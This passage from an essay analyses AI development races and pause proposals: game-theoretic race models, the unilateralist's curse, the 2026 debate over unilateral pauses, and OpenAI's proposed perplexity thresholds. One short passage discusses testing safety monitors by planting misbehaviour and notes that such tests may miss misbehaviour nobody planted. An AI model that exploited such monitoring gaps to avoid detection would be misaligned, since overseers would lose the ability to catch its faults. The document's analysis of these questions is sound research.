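or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. At this level of safety, the second team could overtake only by reducing its own safety to s − Δ, and it would gain no more by winning that way than by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance falls to 50%.

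More information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity each have a skill drawn at random between 0 and 1. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The average lead is one third, and if everyone's skill is public, the chance of disaster rises to about 67%, because a leader with a small advantage knows how little safety it can keep without losing the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

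The model assumes that a team can gain a known amount of safety by slowing down, and that the race ends when the first AI is built. The first assumption, like Gan's assumption about safety research, fits the steady repair of faults better than the search for a missing theorem.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Competition can go wrong even when every developer wants the best for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If any one of several people can take an action that affects them all, the person who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens.

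Suppose the evidence in the standard example supports a credence of 0.85, which is below the break-even credence of 0.909, so nobody should proceed. Each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single developer then has about a 12% chance of making an estimate above the break-even credence. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer does so is 47% with five developers and 72% with ten.

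Physicists faced a similar problem in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish their experiments on whether splitting uranium released the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Secrecy required every group's agreement, and after Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results, Szilard's colleagues in New York published theirs.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that developers in this position give more weight to what the others think. A developer that finds nine equally well-informed rivals have decided to stop should doubt its own estimate. The developers could also pool their estimates or let a majority decide. Giving each developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one could block something worthwhile.

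Pooling works well for estimating failure rates, since ten companies that combine their trials have ten times as much data. But when the question is an open conjecture, all ten may have based their opinions on the same few papers. Their errors are then less independent than the calculation assumes. This makes it less likely that one company will go ahead alone, but it also means that averaging their opinions corrects less of the error.

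### Promises that become costly to keep

A developer might try to influence its rival by promising to stop no matter what the rival does. If the rival proceeds anyway, keeping the promise leaves the developer 2.7 worse off, at −6.4 instead of −3.7. The rival can foresee this and may ignore the promise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The best policy to announce may not be the best one to follow later, and people who foresee this won't rely on the announcement. Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour when it dropped its promise to pause.

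A promise to stop as long as the rival also stops is easier to keep, because a developer with a credence of 0.9 would expect to lose 1 by breaking it. But a small increase in credence can make breaking the promise worthwhile. At 0.92, proceeding alone has an expected value of 1.2, so each developer would go ahead even if it were certain that the other had stopped. If both go ahead, the expected value for each is 0.92 × 7 − 0.08 × 100 = −1.56, although both could have had 0 by stopping.

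This situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises at credences between about 0.909 and 0.935. If the doubt concerns a failure rate, a partner can ask to see the trials that changed the developer's mind. But if it concerns an open conjecture, a developer under commercial pressure can raise its credence from 0.90 to 0.92, and nobody can show the change is unreasonable. A law that fined a developer more than 1.2 for going ahead alone would remove the temptation to do so at a credence of 0.92.

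At 0.9, it may be enough for each developer to see what the other is doing. Suppose one moves first and the other can respond. If the first stops, the second does best to stop too. If the first proceeds, the second will follow, and both can expect −3.7. The first therefore does best to stop. This holds only if each believes that the other has similar doubts and neither can proceed in secret.

### The dispute over unilateral pauses

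In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay that started a long argument among people worried about AI. SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, covers the views that companies concerned about alignment must stop even if their rivals continue, that concerned employees should quit whatever their role, and that concerned countries should restrict AI whether or not others do.

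Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. So he also wants to prepare for Plan C, his name for everything else. If companies that take alignment seriously have stopped, or have lost the employees who care most about it, the developers who remain will be the least careful. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander believes that much of humanity's chance of success lies in Plan C and that SURA sacrifices it to improve the odds of Plan A.

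In *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander, arguing that companies can accept extra monitoring or delays only if they have some market power and a lead over their competitors. In Decker's view, if the leaders paused now, others would catch up and companies would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, which makes an immediate stop seem less urgent.

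Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may fail and considers this Alexander's best point. But a person who is helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and most of the actions Alexander discusses would help both plans somewhat. Mowshowitz expects a reasonable campaign for companies to stop to help overall, even under Plan C, though he is not very certain.

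In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C as one in which careful companies race to extend their lead, pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, concentrate on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. He objects that this is much the same as the ordinary argument for racing, in which the good side must get there first. He argues that any company can believe it is the careful one, and that people should act in ways that would still be good if everyone acted that way.

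Alexander replied that this misrepresents his priorities. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most alignment-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one.

In the two-developer example, Alexander's pessimism about a mutual pause corresponds to a high value of q. The developer should then proceed, but only because it gains 7 instead of 4 if the property holds. Proceeding does not make a catastrophe less likely. Alexander can argue that racing improves safety only if a careful leader could reduce the risk in ways its rivals would not. That is plausible for faults that engineers know how to look for, but much less certain if the leader has only a few months to find a missing theory of alignment.

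#### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a training method, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea of a pause. Irving describes a pause that a single company could define and begin itself. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on new capabilities, and move the people who did this work to alignment research and products. It would invite other companies and countries to join and help improve its definition of a pause, and would resume training if they didn't join.

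The company can define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. Irving also argues that a promise to pause if others do is not always easier to obtain than a pause, because keeping the promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals. Once a company has paused, its rivals can observe that it has done so.

The two-developer example shows why the ability to resume matters. Suppose the rival is currently going ahead, so that carrying on is worth −3.7. If the developer stops for good and the rival follows with probability f, stopping is worth −6.4 × (1 − f), which is better than −3.7 only if f is above 0.42. Now suppose the developer pauses instead, and resumes if the rival doesn't follow, having lost a further 1 through the delay. Pausing is worth −4.7 × (1 − f), which is better than −3.7 as long as f is above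 0.21.

The delay could do more harm in practice. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A long pause could use up that lead just before the company needed it most. The rival also has to recognise the pause as an offer and believe it is genuine, so a company that stops quietly gains little.

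#### Building the brakes

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, treats pauses as one form of capability restraint, his term for the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. He distinguishes this from learning to build AI safely and from judging how dangerous it is. Even if AI systems do most of the safety research, they need time to do it. In Carlsmith's view, people who reject restraint while admitting that survival might require it are planning to die in the cases where it does.

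Carlsmith's strongest claim is that governments and companies should create the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", before they know whether they will need it. This argument from option value can persuade someone who is 95% confident that the next system is safe, because that person might later learn something that lowers their confidence. Preparing to verify a pause also requires far less sacrifice than pausing.

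Restraint can backfire, however. An international body powerful enough to control AI development could concentrate too much power, and a badly designed pause might help authoritarian governments get ahead. If a pause fails, companies might suddenly apply all their accumulated improvements, leaving society little time to adapt. KatjaGrace gives such concerns much less weight, arguing that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

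### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Both leading American developers now say they want to slow down together. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needed to slow. That month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called for common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents.

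OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes the two principles they propose, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

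The news site ai-today.org explains in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that the limits would rise as confidence in safety improves and people become more capable. OpenAI points out that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and says its own pause in training hurt its competitive position. If several companies followed the same rules, each would know what its rivals had to do. In the two-developer example, such an agreement would work by lowering q.

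#### Measuring the threshold

OpenAI wants to use perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a log perplexity of 0.7 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one half.

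OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had introduced this idea about a week earlier. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting transformative new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki doesn't know what they will be and suspects that developers may not be testing for them. He proposes that companies agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

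Davidmanheim objects that simple comparisons between companies would be misleading, because Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 91. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 182 scores 0.50 and appears far past the limit. Testers could correct this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also have to agree on a text that neither model had seen in training.

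Companies can solve these technical problems. A common measure could still make development less safe, since Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model implies that teams may take more risks once they know exactly how close their rivals are. OpenAI has already published how its own scores have changed over time. Publishing scores will improve safety only if companies agree on limits as well as measurements.

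#### What the proposal leaves undefined

OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass it. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. Researchers can test part of this by planting misbehaviour and seeing whether monitors catch it, but the results might not carry over to misbehaviour that nobody planted.

Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies later agree on a fixed perplexity score, because they would all know when to stop. The complaint is much fairer about the rule for continuing, because a limit that rises with confidence in safety is only as strict as the people who decide how confident to be. They will often have to decide while the safety question is still open.

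### The case for an international agreement

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors, and the US lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

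This is Irving's temporary pause applied to countries. Amodei opposes pausing partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That is a strong objection to a country stopping alone and a weaker one to a mutual agreement. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of people who confuse the two. A supporter of a pause keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter eventually says there are real concerns to discuss, such as whether China would refuse to sign or cheat in secret.

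Negotiators have an important advantage because frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specialised supply chain. Inspectors can look for big data centres much more easily than for new ideas. However, Carlsmith warns that better algorithms make any computing power outside the agreement more useful. If better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year, then after a little over four years, 1% of today's computing power could do as much as all of it can now.

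Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. Countries could agree to halt above a set amount of computing power without agreeing on what alignment means or how likely a conjecture is to be true. To approve the next step, they would need a shared safety standard and a way to check that it is met, and inspectors might have to see algorithms that each country wants to keep secret. Countries could agree on a halt now and leave the standard for later, but Carlsmith points out that they may need it quite soon if some development starts to get around the halt.
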